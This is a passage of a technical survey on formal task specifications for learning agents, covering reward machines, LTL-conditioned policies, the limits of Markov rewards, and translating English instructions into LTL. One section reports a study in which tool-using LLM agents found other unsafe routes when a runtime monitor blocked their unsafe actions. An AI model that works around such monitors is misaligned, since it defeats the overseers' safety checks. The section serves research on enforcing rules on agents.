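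Supporters can answer that a formula is only as reliable as its labelling function, and that for many household tasks nobody could write the formula. Ai and colleagues give the example of a cleanly folded T-shirt, whose appearance may be hard to describe even in ordinary language. The kitchen constraint is much easier to formalise, so an engineer could add a monitor that stops the robot at the kitchen door. But the monitor would need a kitchen detector and a rule equivalent to □¬kitchen, so that part of the instruction would again be expressed as a formal goal.

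## The case for formal task descriptions that generate the reward or guide the policy

An engineer who adds a kitchen monitor to a VLA already uses a formal rule to define what the robot must not do and a trained network to handle perception and movement. Many researchers would divide the whole task this way, using a formal language to define it and learning for perception and control, which are hard to write by hand. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) argues that deep learning has made robots much more capable, but that rewards and demonstrations cannot concisely define tasks with many stages, and that policies trained on them come without guarantees.

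The formal description can generate the agent's training reward, or it can be an input to the policy, replacing the English sentence that a VLA would take.

### Reward machines

"Go to the red object, then the green one, then the blue one" defeats an ordinary reward function, because reaching the blue object should earn something only if the agent has already been to the other two. A reward machine adds the missing memory. Li and colleagues define it as a tuple

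(U, u₀, F, AP, δᵤ, δᵣ)

U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F contains the states that end the run. AP is the set of atomic propositions. After each of the agent's steps, the machine receives ω, the set of propositions that are now true. The function δᵤ(u, ω) gives the next machine state, and δᵣ(u, ω) gives the reward.

The colour task needs four machine states. Each arrow below shows the proposition that triggers the transition and the reward it gives. If no arrow applies, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0.

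```
          red, 0         green, 0         blue, 1
--> (u0) --------> (u1) ----------> (u2) ---------> (u3: end)
```

Suppose the agent happens to cross the blue object first and then visits all three in order:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | blue | red | none | green | blue |
| Machine state afterwards | u0 | u0 | u1 | u1 | u2 | u3 |
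| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This machine allows the early visit to blue. If the person objects to that visit, the designer adds arrows from u0 and u1 to a state that ends the run without a reward.

Few people would want to write such machines by hand for long tasks. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, propose them as a common format into which programs can translate many other formal languages. A compiler first turns a formula into a finite automaton that accepts the right label sequences, then attaches a reward to reaching an accepting state. One of their examples asks the agent to build a bridge by gathering wood and iron, whichever comes first, and then using the factory. As a formula, this becomes

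◇(got_wood ∧ ◇used_factory) ∧ ◇(got_iron ∧ ◇used_factory)

With a common format, researchers need only one learning algorithm for all these languages. The algorithm can also use the structure of the machine. If the agent steps onto the green object while it is still looking for red, it earns nothing, but the same step would have completed the second stage in u1. The algorithm can therefore learn about both stages from that step.

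A machine for the kitchen instruction has two arrows from its starting state. *Living_room* ends the run with a reward of 1, and *kitchen* ends it with 0. The short route now earns nothing, while the detour earns 0.31 with the original discount factor of 0.9, and would earn something however long it was. The size of the penalty c mattered in the earlier reward function because the agent could take the penalty and still collect the 1 for arriving, which is impossible here. If someone blocks the detour, though, entering the kitchen and staying put both earn 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer obeying. Changing the kitchen reward to −1 would make staying put the better choice. An ordinary reward function could also end the run in the kitchen, but the machine is necessary when the rule depends on the past, as in "stay out of the kitchen until you have been to the office".

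### Why adding the machine's state makes the reward Markovian

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The colour task's reward is not Markovian. In steps 2 and 6 of the table, the agent could make the same move onto the same blue object, but the move earns 0 in step 2 and 1 in step 6, so no function R(s, a, s′) can return the correct reward for both steps.

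Now treat the pair (s, u), the environment's state and the machine's state together, as the state of a larger MDP. When the agent takes action a:

1. The environment moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).
2. The labelling function gives ω = L(s′).
3. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, ω) and pays r = δᵣ(u, ω).

These steps depend on the earlier history only through u. Steps 2 and 6 of the table no longer conflict, because step 2 starts from u0 and step 6 from u2. Standard reinforcement learning therefore applies, and a policy π(a | s, u) is enough. In the same cell, the policy can head for red in u0 and for green in u1. On an 8 × 8 grid with fixed objects, the agent has 3 × 64 = 192 (s, u) pairs to learn about, because u3 ends the run.

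This is the same construction as the product MDP that LTL planners use, but the agent doesn't need to know T. It can learn by trial and error while a program tracks u.

The argument depends on a correct labelling function, since a detector that mistakes orange for red will put the machine in the wrong state. The labels must also carry enough information. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the label sequence to preserve whatever determines the reward and the end of the run. If the detector reported only "coloured object", no machine could check the order of the colours.

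### RLang: advice about any part of the problem

A reward machine describes only the reward. RLang, the language that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues designed for giving agents partial knowledge, can describe every part of an MDP. For the map with the door, a program might contain these statements, in simplified syntax:

```
Effect:
    if west_of_door and door_locked and action == east:
        next_state = state          # a fact about the dynamics
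    if in_kitchen:
        reward = -1                 # part of the reward
Policy:
    if at_start:
        execute north               # advice about what to do
```

A parser turns the program into a partial model of the world and a partial policy. The program can leave gaps, which the agent fills in by learning. Given the first statement, for example, the agent doesn't have to walk into the locked door to learn that the move fails.

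Language models can now write RLang from ordinary English. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, gave a model the RLang documentation and a task description, and asked for a policy. If the first attempt failed, they added a hint in plain words and asked again. The tasks were set in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room, and it receives a reward only at the end.

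The generated policies were often flawed, and some made the agent walk in circles or alternate between two actions. Kadkol and Wong therefore used each one as advice for a learner that estimates the return of each action. They pretrained the learner on the policy's successful runs. During training, with an exploration rate of ε, the learner acted at random with probability ε/2, followed the advice with probability ε/2, and otherwise took the action it rated highest, so the advice had less influence as ε fell. On the three tasks with keys and doors, a learner without advice earned almost no reward for most of its training, while the advised learner improved much earlier.

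A learner can also pick up mistakes from flawed advice. In a second method, the learner starts with an estimate of how promising each situation is but no preference between actions. To test this, Kadkol and Wong took a good policy for the key-and-box task and replaced one or two of its skills, such as picking up the key, with random actions. The damaged advice still sped up learning.

With RLang, the environment supplies the reward, whereas a reward machine generates it. A mistranslated RLang policy therefore wastes training time without changing what the agent is trained to achieve, but a correct translation doesn't change that goal either. If the RLang policy avoids the kitchen but the environment rewards only fast arrivals, the agent will eventually learn the shorter route through it.

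### Ground-Compose-Reinforce: learning what the symbols mean

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* replaces the usual hand-written labelling function with a learned one. The method has the three stages in its name.

In the grounding stage, the agent receives recorded trajectories labeled with the propositions that were true at each step. It trains a classifier, L̂, to predict these labels from what it observes.

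A person can compose a new task by supplying any reward machine over the same propositions. The machine's rules fix how the propositions combine, so the agent doesn't need examples of the whole task. For example, an agent that can recognise red things and triangles can evaluate "red triangle".

**Reinforce.** The agent practises in the environment without outside reward. After each step, it applies L̂ to the new state, updates the machine and gives itself the reward the machine outputs.

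Random practice may never reach the first reward in a long task, so Li and colleagues add smaller rewards for progress. From the same recordings, the agent learns how close it is to making each proposition true, and how close to making it false. It combines these estimates, taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The value of being in state s with the machine in u is then roughly

V(s, u) ≈ max [ V_φ(s) · (r + γ v(u′)) ], over the arrows leaving u

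where φ is the arrow's condition, V_φ(s) measures how close the agent is to meeting it, r is the arrow's reward and v(u′) is a rough value for the rest of the task. The agent earns a bonus when V rises and loses it when V falls. With five propositions, it has to learn only ten basic estimates, however many tasks people give it later.

The estimates can be wrong. An agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so the minimum rule treats it as close to a red triangle even if the only red triangle is across the map.

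#### The seven tasks

Four of the tasks take place in GeoGrid, an 8 × 8 grid with six coloured shapes in random positions. The GeoGrid recordings are 5,000 runs of 100 random moves. The other three tasks use DrawerWorld, a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Li and colleagues steered the arm by hand for 350 recordings, handling at most one box in each.

The experiments compared the method with two kinds of direct grounding. In direct imitation, a network receives an LTL formula and copies the actions from recordings that fit the formula. The direct reward model learns to predict each task's reward from the history of observations, without a reward machine, and an agent then trains on the predicted rewards. This model had the advantage of being given the test tasks in advance.

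| Task | What earns reward | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Direct imitation | Direct reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Reaching a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Loop | Each repetition of that sequence | 5.36 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Logic | Reaching all six objects, red before blue before green | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | Reaching red, blue and green objects in order, never touching a triangle | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.14 |
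| Lift-Red-Box | Each moment the red box is held up | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Show-Green-Box | Lifting the green box, after opening its drawer if necessary | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The seventh task, Pickup-Each-Box, requires the arm to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn, which none of the recordings shows. Both direct methods scored 0, while Ground-Compose-Reinforce learned the task. This is the best evidence that the agent can combine symbols into behaviour it has never seen.

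The imitation scores in GeoGrid are less informative, because a network that copies random moves can hardly do better than they do. Random moves completed Sequence in 4% of the recordings and averaged −0.84 on Safety, exactly what the imitating network scored. The reward model is a fairer comparison, because its agent could also improve through practice. Although about 200 of the 5,000 recordings completed Sequence, the model predicted rewards near zero for most runs. Its failure was worse in DrawerWorld, where its agent earned high rewards by the model's estimate but almost none by the true labels.

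Without the progress rewards, the method still scored 0.94 on Sequence, but its score fell to 0.23 on Safety and to 0 on Logic and all three robot tasks.

The tests relied heavily on human work for both the tasks and the labels. The agents received reward machines, not English sentences, and the labels in the recordings came from a hand-written function. The experiment shows that an agent can learn such a function from examples, but someone still had to write it first. Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could supply the labels instead. The comparison is also weak evidence about VLAs trained on thousands of hours of data, since these networks were small and learned from scratch.

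#### From English to the machine

To connect the method to ordinary language, Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to write reward machines for the four grid tasks, five times each. GPT-4o wrote correct machines every time for three of the tasks, but each of its attempts at the fourth, Logic, had one wrong transition. The newer o3 was correct every time, and its machines had the same structure as the researchers' own.

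However, their English descriptions were unusually complete. The one for Safety specifies the reward for finishing, the penalty for touching a triangle and when the run ends, all of which are missing from the instruction "Go to the living room but avoid the kitchen".

*ARM-FM* (2025) also uses large pretrained models to generate reward machines, and attaches a plain-language instruction to each machine state. In the colour task, the instruction for state u1 might be "now go to the green object". A second function turns each instruction into a vector. The instructions also help people read and edit the machine.

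### Policies that take a formula as input

Ground-Compose-Reinforce trains a new policy for every task, each taking between 2.5 million and 20 million steps of practice. A household robot can't practice that much for every instruction it hears. Other researchers train one policy on many formulas, and it then follows new ones without further training.

*LTL2Action*, by Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, automatically generates training formulas from a set of more than 10³⁹ possible tasks. One standard form is "get wood while avoiding lava", or ◇get_wood ∧ □¬on_lava, which has the same structure as the kitchen formula. A graph neural network that follows the formula's structure of operators and propositions turns it into a vector for the policy. After each step, the formula is updated to show what remains to be done, using progression, the procedure that Patel and colleagues used to check trajectories.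 Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that with these updates, some optimal policy needs no other memory of the past, so the formula serves the same purpose as the machine state u.

The policy receives the whole remaining formula because an agent that sees only the next subtask can choose badly. Suppose the instruction is "get coal or wood, then use the furnace". Wood is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the furnace, while coal is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from the furnace. An agent that sees only the first subtask takes the wood and needs 13 steps, but the coal route takes 7. The trained policy also handled formulas up to three times larger than those in training.

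*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) uses the formula's Büchi automaton instead. A search finds the paths through the automaton that satisfy the formula, and a program turns each path into a list of pairs, each giving the labels to reach next and the labels to avoid on the way. For the kitchen instruction, the first pair is "reach *living_room*, avoid *kitchen*". During training, the agent is given random lists of these pairs. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for reaching anything it should avoid.

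When a new formula allows several paths, the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. In one example, it may go to either a green or a yellow zone but must never enter a blue one. It goes to yellow, which is safer from where it starts. The method also handles tasks that never end, such as patrolling between two rooms, which LTL2Action can't express.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in three simulated worlds. Success rates across the formulas ranged from 86% to 100% for DeepLTL and from 7% to 100% for LTL2Action. DeepLTL did at least as well as LTL2Action and a third method on every formula. On the first formula, DeepLTL needed about 10 steps on average and LTL2Action about 29.

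Even so, the agent can fail to satisfy a formula it has received correctly, because the policy is still a trained network. Jackermeier and Abate also chose to discount every step, which favours fast routes over reliable ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, an 8-step route that avoids the kitchen nine times out of ten is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.43, while a 12-step route that always avoids it is worth 0.31. DeepLTL also needs a labelling function, which they assume is available.

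### Agents that ignored their instructions

A formula may also help an agent that ignores English instructions. In *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues studied cooking games in TextWorld, where the player reads descriptions and chooses text commands. The player gets an instruction to open a cookbook containing the recipe. Opening the cookbook earns no points, but following the recipe does.

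They tested GATA, then a leading agent for these games. It opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. When the researchers deleted the instructions and retrained it, its scores hardly changed. Forcing it to open the cookbook on the first move didn't improve its performance either. On harder recipes, earlier versions of GATA earned almost 40% of the points while finishing almost no meals, so researchers looking only at points could have missed the problem.

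Tuli and colleagues then added LTL instructions to the agent's input. The first told it to examine the cookbook at the next step. Once it had, a simple hand-built translator turned the recipe into a list such as

◇apple_in_player ∧ ◇meal_in_player ∧ ◇meal_is_consumed

Progression removed each item from the formula as the agent completed it. The formula left out details such as picking up a knife before cutting, which the agent had to learn for itself. The system used GATA's learned record of the game instead of a perfect labelling function. The new agent clearly outperformed GATA on recipes in a single room. Its advantage was smaller with nine rooms because both agents often failed to find the kitchen.

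Part of the gain may come from the rewards rather than the logic. The new agent earned a bonus for completing each LTL instruction, including the one to open the cookbook, so it had an incentive that GATA lacked. The formula alone was not enough, since the agent did worse than the original GATA when the researchers stopped updating the formula. This suggests that the agent mainly needed an accurate list of what was left to do. These agents learned from 20 or 100 games, so the result doesn't show that modern language models would ignore a cookbook.

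### Checking rules while an agent runs

Formal rules can also constrain a language-model agent that wasn't trained on them. A monitor, an ordinary program between the agent and its tools or motors, checks each action the agent proposes. For the kitchen instruction, the monitor tracks the state of the automaton for □¬kitchen. If the agent is beside the kitchen and proposes to move into it, the monitor blocks the move and the agent must propose another action.

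In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing such rules, including those on the monitoring systems AgentSpec, Agent-C and LogicGuard. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents. In one study of a household agent, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't make an agent good at its task. In a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study.

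They also point out that monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of behaviour. Suppose the person on the original loop map adds "within 12 steps" to the kitchen instruction. The detour takes exactly 12 steps. If the agent first moves east, the monitor allows it because the next cell isn't the kitchen. But going back and taking the detour would now take 13 more steps, so the agent can no longer meet the deadline, even though it has made no move that the monitor would block.

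## What each kind of goal can and cannot express

A translator can get an instruction right only if the target language can express it. Each formal language has some instructions it cannot express, and these differ from one language to another.

The languages also specify behaviour in different ways. A list of actions specifies one course of action from one starting point. An LTL formula specifies the set of trajectories that satisfy it, and ranks policies by their probability of producing one. Markov rewards and reward machines both rank all policies by expected return, but only reward machines have memory.

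Even a simple list of actions can express things that a Markov reward can't. To "go two cells east and come back", the agent must make four moves, leaving the middle cell eastwards the first time and westwards the second. Under any Markov reward, some policy that always makes the same move in the same cell is at least as good as this round trip.

### A request that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish a task from the signal that conveys it to an agent. They consider three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

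Their counterexample needs only two states and two actions. In a household version, suppose a robot goes from a bedroom to a study and back, taking either a left or a right corridor each way. Someone asks it to come back by a different corridor from the one it went out by. The state is the robot's current room. Let p and q be the rewards for going out by the left and right corridors, and x and y the rewards for coming back by the left and right.

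| Way out | Way back | Acceptable? | Return for one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | p + γy |
| Right | Left | Yes | q + γx |
| Left | Left | No | p + γx |
| Right | Right | No | q + γy |

Left-then-right beats left-then-left only if y is greater than x, and right-then-left beats right-then-right only if x is greater than y. No choice of rewards satisfies both conditions, whatever the discount factor.

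An engineer could settle for one acceptable policy and reward only "out left, back right". That works unless someone blocks the left corridor on the robot's way out. The robot then goes out by the right corridor and, because the reward still favours it, comes back the same way. A better repair is to record in the state which corridor the robot last used. A reward machine supplies this kind of memory.

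*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make a given set of policies exactly the optimal ones if and only if the set can be defined by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination of them. For such a set, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others is enough. The corridor request does not meet this condition because the permitted way back depends on the way out. Requests for unpredictable behaviour do not meet it either. For example, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

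Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the policy's expected discounted visits to them. Requiring one policy to have a higher expected return than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard linear-programming solver either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or determines that none exist. But the check requires the transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, which someone giving a household instruction doesn't have.

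The researchers tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets don't resemble human requests, so we can't infer from this how often real instructions have the same problem.

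Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This is relevant to the claim that rewards carry over to new buildings.

### Comparing the formalisms

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. For them, an environment E consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. An objective ranks all the policies in that environment, with ties allowed. Write Ord_X(E) for the set of rankings that formalism X can produce in E. Then X can express Y if

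Ord_X(E) ⊇ Ord_Y(E) for every environment E

Two formalisms are incomparable if neither can express the other. The researchers settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs. These are the results for four of the formalisms, including limit-average reward, which scores a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run:

| Formalism | Score it gives a policy | A ranking it cannot produce |
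|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted return | Both "different way back" policies above both "same way back" policies |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with memory | Perfect avoidance on top, with every policy that might ever lapse tied below it |
| LTL | Probability of satisfying the formula | First, second and third place for three policies whose outcomes are certain |
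| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward | One route above another when both end in the same endless loop |

Reward machines can express any Markov reward, because a reward machine with a single state is a Markov reward. In every other pair of these formalisms, each can express goals that the other cannot.

It may seem odd that reward machines can't express LTL, since compilers turn formulas into reward machines. The reason is discounting. Suppose an agent in the living room has a probability α of wandering into the kitchen at each step, and then stays there. With a reward of 1 for each step that starts outside the kitchen and a discount factor of 0.9, the scores are:

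| α | Discounted return | Probability of satisfying □¬kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9.91 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

With any reward machine, a small change in the policy produces only a small change in discounted return. The LTL score drops from 1 to 0 as soon as α is above zero, because even a rare lapse is certain to happen eventually in an endless run. LTL's ranking is not obviously better in this case. It ranks a robot that lapses about once in a thousand steps equal to one that walks straight into the kitchen, though most people would much prefer the first.

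These definitions require a formalism to rank all policies correctly, which is more than an agent needs if it finds the best policy. Subramani and colleagues reply that the order of the lower-ranked policies matters too, because training often stops short of the best one. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, but their negative results also hold for policies with memory.

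LTL and discounted rewards can disagree even about which policy is best. Suppose an agent can reach the living room by jumping a gap, which succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise traps it, or by waiting for a lift, which takes it there with probability q at each step. The lift always comes eventually, so waiting is the better policy under ◇living_room. With a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor γ, jumping is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth q / (1 − γ(1 − q)), which is less than 0.9 when q is small enough.

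If q is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.53, so the agent jumps. Raising γ to 0.99 makes waiting worth 0.92, so the agent waits. But if the lift is slower, with q at 0.05, waiting is worth 0.84 and the agent jumps again. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot choose a reward machine and discount factor that are guaranteed to avoid this problem. The same is true of prohibitions.

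Limit-average rewards solve the problem for "eventually" and "always", because arriving late no longer lowers the reward. They fail for □◇office, which requires the agent to keep returning to the office forever. An average that rewards visits can favour a policy with a 90% chance of visiting often over one that visits rarely but is certain to keep returning, and so to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues show that no single reward machine with average rewards, built only from the formula's propositions, can ensure in every environment that the optimal policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

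### Preferences, and "as quickly as is safe"

An LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so the 12-step detour, a 20-step detour and an hour of wandering before arrival all satisfy ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen. The planners described earlier return short routes because their search algorithms favor short routes. Adding a deadline of 12 steps rules out the two longer trajectories but doesn't make 10 steps better than 12.

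LTL also cannot express "preferably". If the detour is best, staying put is second best, and crossing the kitchen is worst, any formula puts two of these in the same category.

"As quickly as is safe" is harder, partly because it has two readings. On the strict reading, any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. With a finite list of policies, a large enough penalty can reproduce this order. Subramani and colleagues show that once policies can mix actions with any probability, some dictionary-style rankings don't correspond to any single numerical score.

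On the other reading, the robot only has to be safe enough, say 95% of the time, and any further safety has no value. LTL can't express this because it always ranks 99% above 95%. Scoring whole trajectories can't express it either, whatever the scores. Suppose a safe trajectory scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0. A policy that is safe 95% of the time then averages 0.95, while a perfectly safe policy averages 1. The two can tie only if safe and unsafe trajectories have the same score, which makes safety irrelevant. The threshold has to apply to the average score, as it does in one of the 17 formalisms.

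Quantitative logics recover some of these distinctions by replacing true and false with a number. Signal temporal logic (STL) has numerical thresholds and time bounds, and its usual quantitative version scores a trajectory by how much it satisfies or violates a formula. For "always stay at least 1 metre from the kitchen door", the score is the route's smallest distance from the door, in metres, minus 1. A route whose closest point is 1.5 metres from the door scores 0.5, and one whose closest point is 0.8 metres away scores −0.2. The score makes the difference here, since Subramani and colleagues treat ordinary true-or-false STL as equivalent to LTL in discrete time.

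An agent that maximises the margin will keep moving further from the door after it has met the request. The margin also depends only on the worst moment, so passing right beside the door once gives the same margin as standing there all afternoon. When a formula joins two requirements with "and", its margin is the smaller of their two margins, so someone has to decide how many metres of clearance equal a step of spare time.

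Another approach gives each rule a weight and looks for the trajectory that minimizes the total weight of the rules it breaks. "Avoid the kitchen" might have a weight of 10 and "arrive within 12 steps" a weight of 3. This can express "preferably" and keeps each rule readable, but as with the kitchen penalty, the instruction doesn't specify the weights.

### The price of goals without a time limit

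Unbounded goals such as "eventually" and "never" are also hard to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learner is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy after limited practice. In every environment, and for any error ε and failure probability δ, the learner must find a policy within ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of practice steps may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

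They prove that this is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "Reach the living room within 12 steps" is finitary. The formula ◇living_room is not, because the agent might still reach the living room no matter how long it has taken so far. Nor is □¬kitchen, because the agent might still enter the kitchen no matter how long it has stayed out. So neither reading of the kitchen instruction has the guarantee.

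The reason is easiest to see with two unmarked buttons. One takes the agent to the living room and the other locks it out for good, but each press works only with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The agent can practise and start again as often as it likes. Until a press works, it has no evidence about which button is which, so it can only guess. After N presses, the probability that none has worked is (1 − p)^N, and half of the guesses will be wrong. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the agent needs

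N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 10%, that means 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of presses fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues tested several published learning algorithms on this problem and found that the practice they needed rose steeply as p fell.

Discounting restores the guarantee of near-optimal behaviour by giving the hard cases little weight. With a reward of 1 for arriving, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, even the right button has a value of only about 0.01, because the agent will probably arrive very late, so any guess is within about 0.01 of the best policy. A time limit has a similar effect. If the agent has to arrive within 100 steps, the right button succeeds about 9.5% of the time, and a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by no more than that.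 Under ◇living_room, a wrong guess lowers it from 1 to 0. A discounted learner can therefore satisfy the guarantee with a policy that never reaches the living room.

Discounting can also be part of the logic. In the geometric LTL of Littman and colleagues, operators expire at random. If "always" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the probability that entering the kitchen breaks the rule falls from about 98% on step 2 to about 13% on step 200.

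Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee without changing the goal. In the button example, 161 presses are enough if someone tells the agent that p is at least 0.01. A planner with a correct map, including the probabilities, doesn't have to learn them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem also does not stop a learner from eventually finding the best policy. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes existing LTL learners that are guaranteed to do so as impractical, because they need too much training and it is unclear how to choose their key settings. The thesis offers a method that needs less training.

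### Four everyday requests

In the table, the state is the agent's current position and, where relevant, physical measurements such as speed. Rewards are discounted unless noted below.

| Request | List of actions | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the office, then the living room" | For one map and starting point | Not in general | Yes | Yes |
| "Never go into the kitchen" | Only while the list lasts | Only if full avoidance is possible | Only if full avoidance is possible | Yes |
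| "Avoid the kitchen if it isn't too much trouble" | Only a compromise settled in advance | Yes, with a chosen penalty | Yes, with a chosen penalty | No |
| "Carry the soup carefully to the living room" | One careful performance | Through measurable substitutes | Through measurable substitutes | Through fixed limits |

**Order.** Suppose an agent must visit an office before going to its destination. A Markov reward can produce the right behaviour if the office happens to lie on the way, but not if the agent has to retrace its steps, because it must then remember whether it has already visited the office.

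For the **standing prohibition**, a reward of −1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else works if the agent can be certain of staying out. But suppose it must choose between a 2% risk of entering on the first step and certain entry on step 50. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted penalties are 0.02 and about 0.006, so the agent chooses certain entry. With the LTL formula as its goal, it would choose the 2% risk, as the person surely would.

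Rewards express the trade-off best. Without discounting, a penalty of 1 per step and 5 for entering the kitchen makes the agent avoid the kitchen whenever the detour adds fewer than five steps. The detour adds four steps on the map with the door, so the agent uses the door, but it adds eight on the original loop, so the agent crosses the kitchen. LTL can't reproduce this because a formula applies to each trajectory separately, while whether the kitchen is acceptable depends on which other routes exist. For example, "avoid the kitchen or arrive within four steps" would permit the short route through the kitchen even with the door open.

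"Carefully" is hard to express in any of the four kinds of goal, because someone must first decide what to measure. A reward can penalize speed and tilting the bowl, and a reward machine can increase those penalties after a spill. An LTL formula can require the tilt to stay below 10 degrees at all times, but a robot could satisfy it while carrying hot soup past a toddler at full speed.

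## How often translation into a formal language is right

LTL can express both readings of the kitchen instruction, so a correct translation is possible. How often translators get instructions right depends heavily on the test sentences and on what the researchers count as correct. Lang2LTL, the four-step system described earlier, scored 100% in one study and 2% in another.

### Syntax, structure and names

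Suppose a robot is told, "Go to the office and then the living room, but avoid the kitchen," in a building with a second kitchen upstairs, which the robot's map calls kitchen_2. A translator can go wrong at three levels.

| Output | Valid syntax? | Right structure? | Right names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇(office ∧ ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen | No, a bracket is missing | Can't tell | Yes |
| ◇office ∧ ◇living_room ∧ □¬kitchen | Yes | No, the order is lost | Yes |
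| ◇(office ∧ ◇living_room) ∧ □¬kitchen_2 | Yes | Yes | No, it bans the wrong kitchen |
| ◇(office ∧ ◇living_room) ∧ □¬kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A parser can check the syntax. To check the structure, researchers usually replace the names with placeholders and compare the formula with a reference that a person has approved. A program searches for a label sequence that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If none exists, the formulas are logically equivalent, even if they look different. The strictest test makes the same comparison with the real names put back, but none of these tests checks the robot's detector.

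Here too, small error rates add up. Suppose a translator gets the structure right 97% of the time and each of the three names right 90% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The share of fully correct formulas is then

0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.71

Perfecting the structure would raise the share of correct formulas only to 73%, while getting each name right 97% of the time would raise it to 89%. Real errors may not be independent, so without either improvement the share could be anywhere from 67%, if no two errors fell in the same formula, to 90%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

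### What happens when the names count

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured this drop on a benchmark with three settings: traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. Each setting has a fixed vocabulary of predicates, such as "deliver", and of objects they can apply to. The translator has to use that vocabulary whatever words the person chose. In one example, someone asks a robot to find "the bookbag" and deliver it to "shipping", and the translator has to write these as backpack and loading_dock.

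Two earlier translators, Lang2LTL and NL2TL, got the structure right for 95–100% of sentences, while a third, which relied on prompting GPT-4.1, got about 42% right. Only Lang2LTL was designed to choose the names as well, and its scores fell sharply when names were scored too.

| Setting | Lang2LTL, single propositions | That score squared | Lang2LTL, whole formulas | GinSign, whole formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
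| Traffic lights | 86.2% | 74% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 77.6% | 60% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 61.8% | 38% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

The second and third columns of scores are very close, as we'd expect if a typical formula had about two propositions and Lang2LTL made independent mistakes on them. The agreement is only rough evidence, because the first column is an F1 score rather than a plain success rate.

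The warehouse was hardest because people's words for its items often look nothing like the system's names for them, and Lang2LTL picks the name whose vector is most similar to the phrase. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the difficulty, since the warehouse has 82 objects and the traffic setting has 175. A home robot would have the same trouble if its owner said "the lounge" but the room was labeled room_14 on its map.

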